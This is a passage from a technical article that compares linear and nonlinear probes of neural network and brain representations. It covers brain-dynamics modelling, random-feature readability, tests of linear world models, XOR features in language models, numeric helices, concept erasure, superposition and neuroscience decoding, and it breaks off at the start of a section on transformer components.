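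These gains came from structural scans, but on functional scans, simple models have remained hard to beat. Marraffini, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum*, tested six published brain foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of scans. None predicted personal characteristics as accurately as kernel ridge regression on functional connectivity, a table of how strongly activity in different brain regions is related. The choice of label also matters. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) found that a simple connectivity baseline was hard for foundation models to beat on clinical diagnoses, but that most of them beat it on momentary states, such as the task a person was doing.

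### Predicting the next moment of brain activity

Individual neurons behave nonlinearly, so many neuroscientists assumed that an accurate model of the whole brain would have to be nonlinear as well. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, tested this on functional scans of 700 people at rest and on recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 122 others. Each model had to predict the next measurement from earlier ones. The simplest linear model was

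y(t) − y(t−1) = W y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) lists the activity of every region at time t, W is a table of weights, and e(t) is the part the model can't predict.

Linear models of this type, with some additional past measurements, predicted best on both kinds of data. The nonlinear models included MLPs, convolutional and recurrent networks, and models based on the physiology of groups of neurons, and most did worse than the linear ones. On the functional scans, the MLP did worse than a baseline that always predicted no change, although output weights of zero would have given the same predictions as that baseline. Nozari and colleagues acknowledge that poor fitting or too little data may be the cause, so the MLP's failure is weak evidence that the signals are linear.

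Their comparison of pairs of regions is more convincing. For each pair, they estimated the average next change in one region at every level of activity in the other, without assuming a shape for the relation. With enough data, no model that uses only the second region's activity can have a lower squared error than this average. A linear model did as well as the estimate, or slightly better. The estimate must have contained some error, since a linear model could not have beaten the exact average, but the result still suggests that any curvature in the relation between two regions is small.

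Comparing pairs of regions can't rule out nonlinear relations among three or more, however. If activity in one region depended on the product of activity in two others, each of the two might predict nothing on its own, as in the XOR example. Every pairwise model, linear or nonlinear, would then fail. Estimating the best predictor from all 116 regions at once would have required far more data than Nozari and colleagues had.

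### Why averages look linear

Nozari and colleagues then simulated signals with a known nonlinear relation, the S-shaped curve y = tanh(x), and found four ways to hide it:

- **Averaging over space.** A scanner measures many neurons together. When they averaged about five or more independent pairs of x and y, the relation between the averages was practically linear.
- **Averaging over time.** Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, so a scan smooths out rapid changes. Smoothing x and y had a similar effect.
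- **Measurement noise.** Noise as strong as the signal hid the curve completely, even without averaging. They estimate that the signal in real functional scans is 2 to 14 times as strong as the noise, which may still be enough noise to hide what averaging leaves.
- **Too few samples.** With 1,000 time points and no noise, their best nonlinear method stopped beating a linear one at about 40 dimensions.

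A simpler curve shows how quickly averaging works. Suppose N neurons have independent inputs x₁, …, x_N, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and each neuron outputs the square of its input. For a single neuron, a nonlinear model predicts the output perfectly and a linear model has an R² of 0. Now suppose that a researcher sees only the average input x̄ and the average output. The best prediction of the average output is

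x̄² + (N − 1)/N

and its R² is 1/N. With 5 neurons it is 0.2, and with 100 it is 0.01. If each neuron's output were proportional to its input instead, the average input would predict the average output perfectly for any N. The tanh curve is between these two cases. Averaging independent pairs leaves its linear R² unchanged and pulls the best nonlinear R² down to the same level.

Averaging hides the nonlinearity only if the neurons are at least partly independent. If they all received the same input, averaging would change nothing. In the simulations, the nonlinear advantage vanished when the correlation between neurons decreased with distance. In a more realistic model of spiking neurons, hiding the nonlinearity took more than a few neurons, but no more than 100 to 10,000.

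Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of nonlinear resonance on human cortical oscillations*, dispute that averaging removes nonlinearity from brain signals. They looked for fixed relations between the phases of different frequencies, which a linear system with Gaussian input would not produce. They found nonlinear structure in 81.6% of scalp recordings and 67.9% of recordings from inside the brain. Most of this structure was in rhythms such as alpha waves, while the irregular background activity inside the brain had no detectable nonlinearity of this kind. This fits the exception for correlated neurons, since a strong rhythm requires many neurons to fire together.

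The two studies can both be right because Wang and colleagues tested whether any nonlinearity was present, while Nozari and colleagues measured whether it improved predictions. A nonlinear effect can be statistically clear and still add almost nothing to R². Nozari and colleagues also studied only people at rest. *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* fitted one nonlinear model to each person's scans at rest and during a memory task, and that model predicted brain activity better than several linear models.

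### What carries over to network activations

Researchers read a network's activations directly from computer memory, without the measurement error of a brain scanner. Running a frozen network twice on the same input gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. But other influences can have effects similar to those of measurement error.

The activation along the direction that represents a sentence's tense may also vary with the sentence's topic or length. This variation acts like noise for a tense probe, and a probe that needs the product of two such features is affected by the noise in both. If both features have a ρ of 0.5, the product loses three quarters of its contribution to R², while a property that depends on only one of them loses half. Unlike scanner noise, this variation may be correctable, because a probe that can read the topic from other entries in the activation can subtract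 its effect. The population gap then shrinks only by as much as the probe can't correct, although an MLP has to learn both the correction and the product from the same examples.

Researchers can also measure this kind of noise, because they control the input. They can keep a sentence's tense fixed, vary everything else, and see how much the activation moves along the tense direction.

**Wrong labels.** If a share p of yes/no labels is wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of A has a measured accuracy of

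p + (1 − 2p) × A

If 10% of the labels are randomly wrong, an MLP's true lead of 5 points over a linear probe would appear as 4. Random errors that affect fewer than half the labels don't move the best boundary, so they make any curve in it harder to detect without removing the curve. Systematic errors can make the labels more linearly readable than the concept itself. This would happen if annotators judged sarcasm by looking for exclamation marks and the activations encoded exclamation marks linearly. Both kinds of error also lower the best achievable score. In brain research, *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* found that unreliable behavioral measures can markedly limit how well scans predict them.

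Averaging activations over the tokens of a text resembles averaging signals over neurons. If part of the label's variance comes from the average square of a feature that varies independently from token to token, a probe on the averaged activation can recover only about 1/N of that part, where N is the number of tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, that is about 1%, which leaves almost nothing for an MLP to find. A feature that all the tokens share, such as the language of the text, survives averaging, as a brain rhythm does.

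Nozari and colleagues' pairwise check also has a counterpart for probes. Researchers can sort held-out examples by the linear probe's output, divide them into 20 groups, and compare each group's average label with its average prediction. For a numerical property, a consistent bend in the plot of these averages would show that the relation is curved along the probe's direction, even if an MLP had failed to find the curve. With 2,000 held-out examples, each average rests on 100 labels, so the check needs far less data than a search through thousands of dimensions. But it can miss a product of two other features because it covers only one direction.

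## Linear readability without a linear feature

Even when researchers have dealt with poor training, small samples and noise, and the population gap is close to zero, the network may not encode the property along a direction. A linear probe can assemble latitude from separate country features, for example. More generally, the activations may be so rich that a weighted sum of their entries can reproduce almost any property of the input. The network may also encode the property twice, once linearly and once in a nonlinear form that adds nothing to the score.

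### Why random features are linearly readable

In a network with random, untrained weights, each entry of the activation is some arbitrary nonlinear function ψ(x, ω) of the input x, where ω stands for the random weights behind that entry. We can write many smooth properties z as an average over all the features such a network might have had:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x, ω)]

Here β(ω) is how much the feature with weights ω should count, and E is the average over random weights. A network with d entries contains a random sample of d features. A linear probe can estimate the average from this sample, much as a pollster does, by giving entry i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d. If no feature is ever larger than K and the average of β² is at most B², the probe's expected squared error is at most

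K²B²/d

If KB = 5 and the property has a variance of one, 1,000 entries reduce the expected error to 0.025, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.975. Properties that change more abruptly have a larger B. If KB = 50, the same guarantee requires 100,000 entries.

Cover's theorem explains how a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels in its training data, but a linear probe on the features of a random network can also predict new examples. Those features are already nonlinear functions of the input, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them. When the probe leaves almost no error, an MLP can hardly improve on it, and the population gap is close to zero even though the network has learned nothing.

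### Predicting the activations from the properties

Kutluozen and colleagues use this argument to show that a high linear score is compatible with two very different kinds of representation. In one, the probed properties account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, they are a small part of something much more complicated. To separate the two, they define a linear world model as a network whose activations have the form

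h = W z + μ + ε

where z lists the properties, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance one, μ is a constant, and ε is everything else. The rest must be uncorrelated with the properties, and its variance must be at most σ² times the variance of W z. If σ² is small, h is close to a flat copy of the properties.

This definition is much stricter than requiring a linear feature. A network with a separate direction for each of a thousand equally strong properties would fail it for any ten of them. Failing it is therefore not evidence that a property lacks its own direction.

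Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests of the definition. The first, reverse predictivity, uses a linear model to predict the activations from the properties. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that this model explains. Suppose an activation has 1,000 entries, each with variance one. Two of the entries are the properties, and the other 998 are unrelated to them. A linear probe reads the properties perfectly, but the reverse R² is 0.002.

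A linear function of r properties can vary along at most r directions, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of the activations' variance that their top r principal components explain. Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling and also report the reverse R² divided by this ceiling.

The second test, spectral concentration, rescales the top r principal components to equal variance and averages the share of each component that is a linear function of the properties. The third, transfer, trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

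They tried the tests on small networks whose inputs were curved functions of two known numbers. Some networks had random weights. Others learned to output the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay. With 1,024 entries, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Forward R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
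| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

All three networks have a perfect forward score, so no nonlinear probe could have done better on any of them, but their reverse R² values differ clearly. Weight decay probably raises the reverse R² because it penalizes the large readout weights needed to read a number from a direction with little variance.

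However, dividing reverse R² by its ceiling makes the comparison less clear. The random network's reverse R² is about 0.8 of its ceiling, because its two leading components are mostly linear in the two numbers. It differs from the trained networks in how much of its variance lies outside those components, and the division removes this difference.

### Pretrained image networks

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to networks for images. They generated 10,000 scenes with four people and two animals, and drew each scene in two styles, called AquaWorld and WestWorld. The properties were the two position coordinates of each person and animal, 12 in all. These are the results for DINOv3-B/16, a network pretrained on unlabeled photographs, and for copies with random weights:

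| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling, AquaWorld | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The positions account for only about a third of the variance that they could (0.31 averaged over both styles), so a forward R² of 0.88 doesn't show that the network organizes scenes by position. The random networks do much worse on all the measures, so random features alone don't explain the pretrained network's score. Kutluozen and colleagues place the pretrained network between a random network and a linear world model.

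Tuning the ridge penalty doubled the random network's forward R². The activations of random networks vary much less than those of trained networks, so a fixed penalty constrains their probes more. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore exaggerate what training contributed if researchers don't tune the penalty for each probe.

Random features sometimes match trained ones. An untrained ResNet-50, whose activations have 2,048 entries, reached a forward R² of 0.95 on the positions, compared with 0.93 for the trained version. From smaller to larger versions of DINOv3, the forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so positions could be decoded more accurately but accounted for less of the variance in the activations. The lower reverse R² is no reason to think that a larger network's position features are less linear, because a larger network has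 more things to represent.

A high reverse R² can also be misleading. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on plain backgrounds, random DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained network only 0.09, even though the shapes' properties were decoded better from the pretrained network. When an image contains one object, its position and size determine most of the pixels, so a random network scores well if its activations stay close to the pixels. On another dataset, the comparison between trained and random networks changed sign when Kutluozen and colleagues encoded the same properties differently.

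High scores on all three tests are thus necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen properties. Because the tests are linear, a model with low scores could still have an orderly but curved map of those properties. Kutluozen and colleagues ran the tests only on vision models, but researchers could also run them on language models.

### Counting the directions

For language models, the number of directions a probe needs gives some indication of whether it is exploiting a rich representation. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained MLP probes on only a few weighted sums of the activation and looked for the smallest number of sums that kept accuracy within 5 points of the best. On ELMo's first layer, part-of-speech tags needed 5 weighted sums out of a possible 1,024, while random control labels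 needed 256. A probe that looks up labels word by word needs many directions to tell the words apart, but the real tags can be predicted from a few.

A property can occupy few directions and still be nonlinear within them, so Hernandez and Andreas also trained linear probes with the same number of directions. The accuracies on ELMo were:

| Layer and task | Directions | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
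| First, part-of-speech tags | 5 | 94% | 93% |
| First, dependency edges | 13 | 80% | 84% |
| Second, part-of-speech tags | 6 | 93% | 93% |
| Second, dependency edges | 21 | 72% | 79% |

At equal rank, the two probes tie on tags, but the MLP does better on edges. With all 1,024 directions, a linear probe reached 85% on edges in the first layer, which removes most of the MLP's advantage there. A linear probe can thus make up for a nonlinear code in a few directions by drawing on many others.

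### XORs that nobody asked for

Linear probes can sometimes read the XOR of two unrelated features from a language model's activations. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post, Sam Marks took statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could classify the speaker and whether the statement contained "not". They could also classify the XOR of the two, with almost perfect accuracy on held-out statements. If the activations had contained only the two features, no linear rule could have exceeded 75% accuracy on the XOR.

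The model has no obvious use for this XOR, and random nonlinear processing doesn't seem to explain why probes can read it. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the speaker and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR didn't exceed 75%.

The effect is not universal. One commenter on the post used a different model and combined the speaker with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes classified each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR. Others found that on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes for the XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and at one point in training.

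Another reply suggested that the model might compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Let a and b be 1 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent, and let δ be the extra change when both are present:

h = a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·δ

The XOR equals a + b − 2ab. If δ is not a linear combination of v_a and v_b, a probe with w·v_a = 1, w·v_b = 1 and w·δ = −2 outputs the XOR exactly. So the XOR can be linearly readable even if the model doesn't compute it for any purpose, because any systematic interference between the two features is enough. If δ is small, the weights must be large, which amplifies noise. This would fit Marks's observation that the speaker and the negation appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR only became visible from the sixth on.

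A researcher who plants the XOR of two features as a nonlinear label for a positive control may find that the linear probe predicts the label as well as the MLP does. The control then can't show whether the MLP can detect nonlinear structure, so the researcher should first confirm that the linear probe fails on the planted label.

### Telling a feature from a by-product

Transfer can help to separate a basic feature from an XOR that is readable as a by-product. Let a and b now be +1 or −1, and let the activation be

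h = (a, b, s·ab)

where s is the strength of the product. Suppose we train a probe for a only on data where b = +1. The third entry then equals s·a, so it is a useful clue, and a fitted probe will typically use the first and third entries in the proportion 1 to s. Its score is a + s²ab. When b changes to −1, the score becomes a(1 − s²).

If s is less than one, the score still has the right sign, so the probe transfers with a smaller margin. If s equals one, the score is always zero and the probe can only guess. A probe for the product ab, trained on the same data, learns the same weights because a and ab are identical there. If s is less than one, that probe is always wrong when b changes to −1.

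Marks's transfer results are consistent with this explanation. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on ordinary statements did worse on negated ones. The XOR of truth and negation indicates whether the city is in the named country, which would be useful for a language model to represent strongly.

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables at once, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if the response isn't a sum of separate responses to each. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) reported many neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. A population of them can give every combination of the variables' values its own independent pattern, and a linear decoder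 can then read any grouping of the combinations, including meaningless ones. Three yes/no variables have eight combinations, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and only three of those splits correspond to the variables.

Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, therefore trained decoders on some combinations and tested them on others. Variables such as task context passed this test, though linear decoders could also read many other groupings. Kutluozen and colleagues relate their transfer test to this one. If the examples in a probing study already vary in a second property, researchers can run the test without new data by holding that property fixed in training and changing it in testing.

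### Two codes for the same property

Linear and nonlinear probes can also score equally when an activation contains a nonlinear code alongside a linear one. On the earlier activation (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), a linear probe and an MLP can tell equally well whether x₁ and x₂ differ, because both can read the third entry. The first two entries also determine the answer, but only a nonlinear probe could get it from them. Equal scores therefore show only that any nonlinear code adds nothing to the linear one.

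Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) provide a real example in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models about 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, then trained ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. Following Gurnee and Tegmark, they also trained an MLP with 256 hidden units. The MLP did not clearly outperform ridge regression, and they concluded that the models represent number values linearly, "or at least near-linearly".

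Linear and nonlinear probes can easily tie when the target is a number's logarithm. If the numbers were spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone would account for about 99% of the variance in their logarithms, so a probe could get a very high R² without decoding any digit's value. The linear probes had very high R² scores, but at every layer, fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true number. Zhu and colleagues mention a stronger nonlinear encoding as one possible reason.

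Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such an encoding in three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used numbers from 0 to 99, which these models represent as single tokens. The leading principal component of GPT-J's activations was roughly a straight line in the number a. But the activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted each activation as a weighted sum of nine functions:

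a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle make a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. The full structure combines the line with several circles and is called a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and the one with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

To check whether addition depends on this structure, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with a fitted one for the original number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. These are the largest rises at any layer:

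| Inserted activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Powers of a from 1 to 9 | 3.09 |

The circles restored most of the effect without the line. Nine powers of a, which include the line, restored much less. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by rotating the circles, using identities such as

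cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

though they couldn't isolate this step inside the model. The helix is also not the whole story, since it did worse than principal components on three of their six tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

The two studies don't contradict each other. They used different models and ranges of numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not compare linear probes with MLPs. But a small example shows how such a comparison could miss the circles. Suppose the line gives the value of a number from 0 to 99 with an error that has a standard deviation of 2, while the circle with period 10 gives the last digit exactly. A nonlinear probe can pick the number with the right last digit that is closest to the line's estimate:

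| Probe | R² | Exactly right after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.995 | 20% |
| Nonlinear | 0.999 | 99% |

A researcher who looked only at R² would call this a tie. The circles hardly matter for a number's rough size, but a model needs them to give the exact sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark have preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add much less accurately with the line alone, because the line is noisy.

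### Erasing the linear code

Researchers can look for a second code by removing everything a linear probe could use and training an MLP on what remains. *LEACE* (2023) gives a precise method for the removal. It proves that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the probe's average output is also the same for every class. With a convex loss, replacing the probe's outputs with that shared average can't increase the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

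The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change to the activations that achieves this. For a yes/no property or a single number, its formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − (ŷ − ȳ) × c / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction of the best least-squares probe, ȳ is the average label, and c lists the covariance of each entry of h with the label. The method reads the linear prediction from the activation and then subtracts the pattern that usually accompanies it. For properties that are numbers, the guarantee holds only for squared error.

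An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats. To erase parts of speech from BERT, it removed 360 dimensions and still left linear classifiers slightly better than guessing. *LEACE* removed 17, and linear classifiers then did no better than guessing. In a search for a second code, removing hundreds of dimensions could destroy that code too.

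The whole test takes four steps:

1. Fit the eraser on one part of the data.
2. Apply it to the rest, and split the rest into training and test sets.
3. Retrain the linear probe on the erased activations and confirm that it is close to chance.
4. Train the MLP on the same activations.

On (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), the eraser sets the third entry to a constant. The linear probe's accuracy falls to chance, but the MLP still gets every answer right from the first two entries. On the number helix, the eraser would remove the linear information about a number's size but leave enough of the circles for an MLP to recover the size.

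In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a refitted linear probe for an input's background had an AUROC of 0.59 after linear erasure, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The erasure had made the classes' average activations equal, but the classes still spread out in different directions, which a nonlinear probe could detect.

### What can go wrong with the erasure test

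An MLP's success after erasure shows that the activations contain nonlinear information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a network encodes tense along a direction, and past-tense sentences happen to vary more in topic. After erasure, activations far from the average are more likely to come from past-tense sentences. An MLP can use this difference to predict tense, even though the network encodes tense only linearly.

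Correlated properties can have a similar effect. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that a method that preserves information about one property may have to preserve some about a correlated one. The paper therefore also trains separate linear probes within each class of the preserved property. Suppose an eraser removes gender from biographies but preserves profession. Women's activations could still lie to one side of men's among nurses and to the opposite side among surgeons. The overall averages for women and men would be equal, but a linear probe within either profession would still detect gender.

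The test can also miss a second code. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried three probes after nonlinear erasure, on data where always giving the most common answer was right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer MLP reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbor classifier 57.3%. A researcher who used only the MLP would have underestimated the remaining information. The MLP therefore needs a positive control both before and after erasure.

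With a small dataset, each activation may have more entries than there are examples, in which case the least-squares probe fits its training labels perfectly. The eraser then subtracts the true label's pattern from those examples, but on new examples it subtracts a pattern based on a poor guess at the label. An MLP trained on the same examples would then be tested on a different kind of activation, and could fail for that reason alone. The eraser therefore needs to be fitted on a separate part of the data, with many more examples than entries.

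Erasure applies only to the layer where researchers perform it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent, which reduced a linear probe's R² from 0.903 to about zero. After the next attention step, a new linear probe could read the property nearly as well as without the erasure. The network may have recomputed the property from the remaining information or formed a different representation of it. Either way, the erased activations must still have contained the necessary information, even though no linear probe could read the property from them.

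Accuracy can also mislead, because it isn't a convex loss. In the XOR example, the two classes have the same average, yet a hand-picked linear rule gets three of the four corners right. Researchers should therefore check the erasure with cross-entropy or squared error, not accuracy alone.

### When linear features defeat a linear probe

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a linear probe can also fail on a representation that is linear in its features, so its failure doesn't show that the features are nonlinear. Networks may represent more features than their activations have entries, an arrangement called superposition. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so they interfere with one another.

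In the simplest case, two features share one line and point in opposite directions:

h = x₁ − x₂

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and never occur together. The network stores them in a single dimension as h = x₁ − x₂, so each feature always adds the same amount in the same direction. The best linear probe for x₁ has an R² of only 0.53, because it can't output 1 when x₁ is present and 0 both when x₂ is present and when neither is. An MLP with one hidden unit recovers x₁ exactly, since ReLU(h) = x₁. Its R² is therefore 0.47 higher, although both features are linear.

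For any set of uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear probes add up to at most d, the number of entries in the activation vector. With 40,960 features and 4,096 entries, the average R² can't exceed 0.1, however much data the researcher has.

Whether an MLP outperforms a linear probe here depends on the score. Suppose the features have random directions of length one, and about 50 of them are present in any input, each with a value of 1. Projecting h onto one feature's direction gives its value plus interference with a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. A threshold at one half detects the feature almost perfectly, so a linear probe's AUROC is close to 1 and an MLP only ties it. But because each feature is so rare, the linear probe's R² is only about 0.09. An MLP that applies the threshold has an R² of almost 1, so the property looks strongly nonlinear by that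 score.

If 1,000 features are present at once, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and the threshold gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. To do better, a probe would have to estimate which other features are present and subtract their effects. An MLP with 256 hidden units and a few thousand examples may be unable to learn this. Both probes would then get the same mediocre score, and a researcher might conclude that the network encodes the property only weakly, even though the network adds a fixed direction whenever the property is present.

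## Whether a linear readout shows representation and use

A linear probe can predict a property from a weighted sum that no later part of the network computes. Neuroscientists still care about linear readability, and their standard reason is that a neuron computes something close to a weighted sum, so a single neuron further along could extract whatever a linear decoder can.

### What a single neuron could read

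DiCarlo and Cox developed this argument for vision in *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007). About a million ganglion cells carry signals out of the eye, and their responses to a face change whenever the face turns, moves or changes size. If each cell's activity is one coordinate, all the responses that one face can produce form a curved surface in a million dimensions. The surfaces for two faces don't cross, so the responses contain the information needed to tell the faces apart. But the surfaces are tangled "like two sheets of paper crumpled together", and no flat boundary separates them.

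DiCarlo and Cox argue that the visual system flattens these surfaces step by step until a linear rule can separate them. They test for linear rules because a single neuron can implement such a rule by summing its weighted inputs and applying a threshold. Neuroscientists often call linearly decodable information explicit, meaning that later neurons can extract it in one step.

DiCarlo and Cox's main evidence comes from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, the highest stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Linear classifiers could read an object's category from these neurons within 300 milliseconds, despite changes in the object's position and size. Nonlinear classifiers were not substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, an early visual area, so they attribute the success to the representation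 in IT rather than to the classifiers.

The V1 comparison is less helpful for interpreting the tie between linear and nonlinear classifiers. If the nonlinear classifiers also failed on V1, either 200 simulated neurons contained too little information or the classifiers couldn't extract the information that was there. If they couldn't extract it, they could also have missed nonlinear structure in IT.

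A successful linear readout also doesn't show how individual neurons respond. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two versions of inferior temporal (IT) cortex responding to two faces. In one, each neuron responded to a face's identity regardless of pose, position or size. In the other, each neuron preferred one of the faces but also responded more strongly to some poses and positions than to others. A linear boundary separated the two faces in both versions, but only the second version contained information about pose.

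### The same information in two formats

An experiment on visual search separates the amount of information in a brain area from its format. Pagan, Urban and colleagues published it in 2013, and Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust analyzed the recordings further in *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2016). Monkeys saw a target image and then a series of images, and had to shift their gaze to a dot when the target reappeared. Four images served as both targets and test images, giving 16 combinations, of which 4 were matches and 12 were distractors.

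The researchers recorded from IT and from perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT. They pooled 164 neurons per area across sessions and counted spikes from 50 to 220 milliseconds after each image appeared, before the monkeys moved their eyes. They then used decoders to distinguish matches from distractors. Each comparison used all four matches and one of the nine possible sets of four distractors in which every image and every target appears once.

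With this design, a linear decoder can succeed only if some neurons combine the image on the screen and the remembered target nonlinearly. If every neuron simply added a response to the image and a response to the target, the average response would be the same for both classes, because each class contains every image once and every target once. *LEACE* proved that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

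A linear decoder on perirhinal cortex did about as well as a nonlinear maximum-likelihood decoder on inferotemporal cortex (IT), but a linear decoder on IT did significantly worse. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the two areas contain about the same total information about matches, but more of it is linearly readable in perirhinal cortex. *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* (2015), a dissertation on the experiment, describes this as a more "explicit" format.

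The 2016 analysis also shows how the brain could convert one format into the other. It used a quadratic decoder:

f(r) = Σ λᵢ (eᵢ · r)² + m · r + k

Here r is the vector of the 164 responses, m and the λᵢ are weights, k is a constant, and the eᵢ are directions along which matches and distractors vary by different amounts. Squaring turns a difference in variance into a difference in averages, as in the earlier example of a direction that stores both food and countries. On IT, this decoder beat the linear one (p = 0.022) and performed almost as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder. *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*, a conference abstract by Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust, uses a similar model and concludes that most of the information about matches in IT lies in such differences in variance.

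Neurons could compute the formula in two stages, each a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear step. If perirhinal cortex does something similar, it uses information in IT that a linear decoder can't extract. A linear decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that the brain doesn't use the information.

The experiment also provides some evidence that the linear readability in perirhinal cortex is not a by-product of random mixing, which can make almost any property linearly readable. When Pagan and colleagues replaced the chosen directions with 164 random ones, each followed by a nonlinear step, a linear decoder did no better than on IT itself. Even 1,000 random directions helped only a little, though about 14,000 would be enough to match the quadratic decoder. A sample of 164 perirhinal neurons did much better than the 164 random directions, which would be unexpected if those neurons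 were random mixtures of IT neurons. However, perirhinal neurons receive input from many more IT neurons than the researchers recorded.

### From decoding to representation

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) deny that decoding a property from brain activity shows that the brain represents it. The inference from decoding to representation goes roughly like this:

1. A linear decoder can predict the property from activity in a brain area.
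2. The activity therefore contains information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.
3. A later neuron computes roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could extract this information too.
4. The area therefore represents the property.

The weakest step is from 3 to 4. Saying that activity represents a property usually implies that the rest of the brain treats it as a sign of that property. Premise 3 shows only that a neuron with suitable connections could do so. The experimenter chose the decoder's weights using labeled trials, and there may be no neuron with those weights. In the search experiment, the decoder combined neurons recorded in different sessions, and perhaps no single neuron receives input from all of them. The decoder may also rely on something that accompanies the property. The monkeys had to move their eyes after a match but not after a distractor, so activity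 that prepares an eye movement could help a decoder detect matches.

A defender can reply that decoding is a first step and that further evidence can connect the decoded signal to behavior. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, trained two monkeys on a harder version of the search task, in which the targets varied in position, size and background. They found a linearly readable match signal in IT that reflected the monkeys' mistakes. A decoded signal that is wrong when the animal is wrong is more likely to be part of how the animal decides. But this is still a correlation, since a lapse of attention could disturb both the signal and the decision.

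Neuroscientists also disagree about whether linear decoders are the right tool. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive. Ivanova and colleagues, who are in the second group, argue that the choice between linear and nonlinear maps should depend on the research goal. A researcher testing whether a brain area contains some information should use the decoder that predicts best, while one studying what a particular later area could read should use a decoder that matches what that later area can compute.

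### What a transformer component can read

Matching the decoder to its reader is easier in a transformer, because researchers know exactly what each component computes. Every component normalizes the activation and multiplies it by a table of weights, but what happens next differs:

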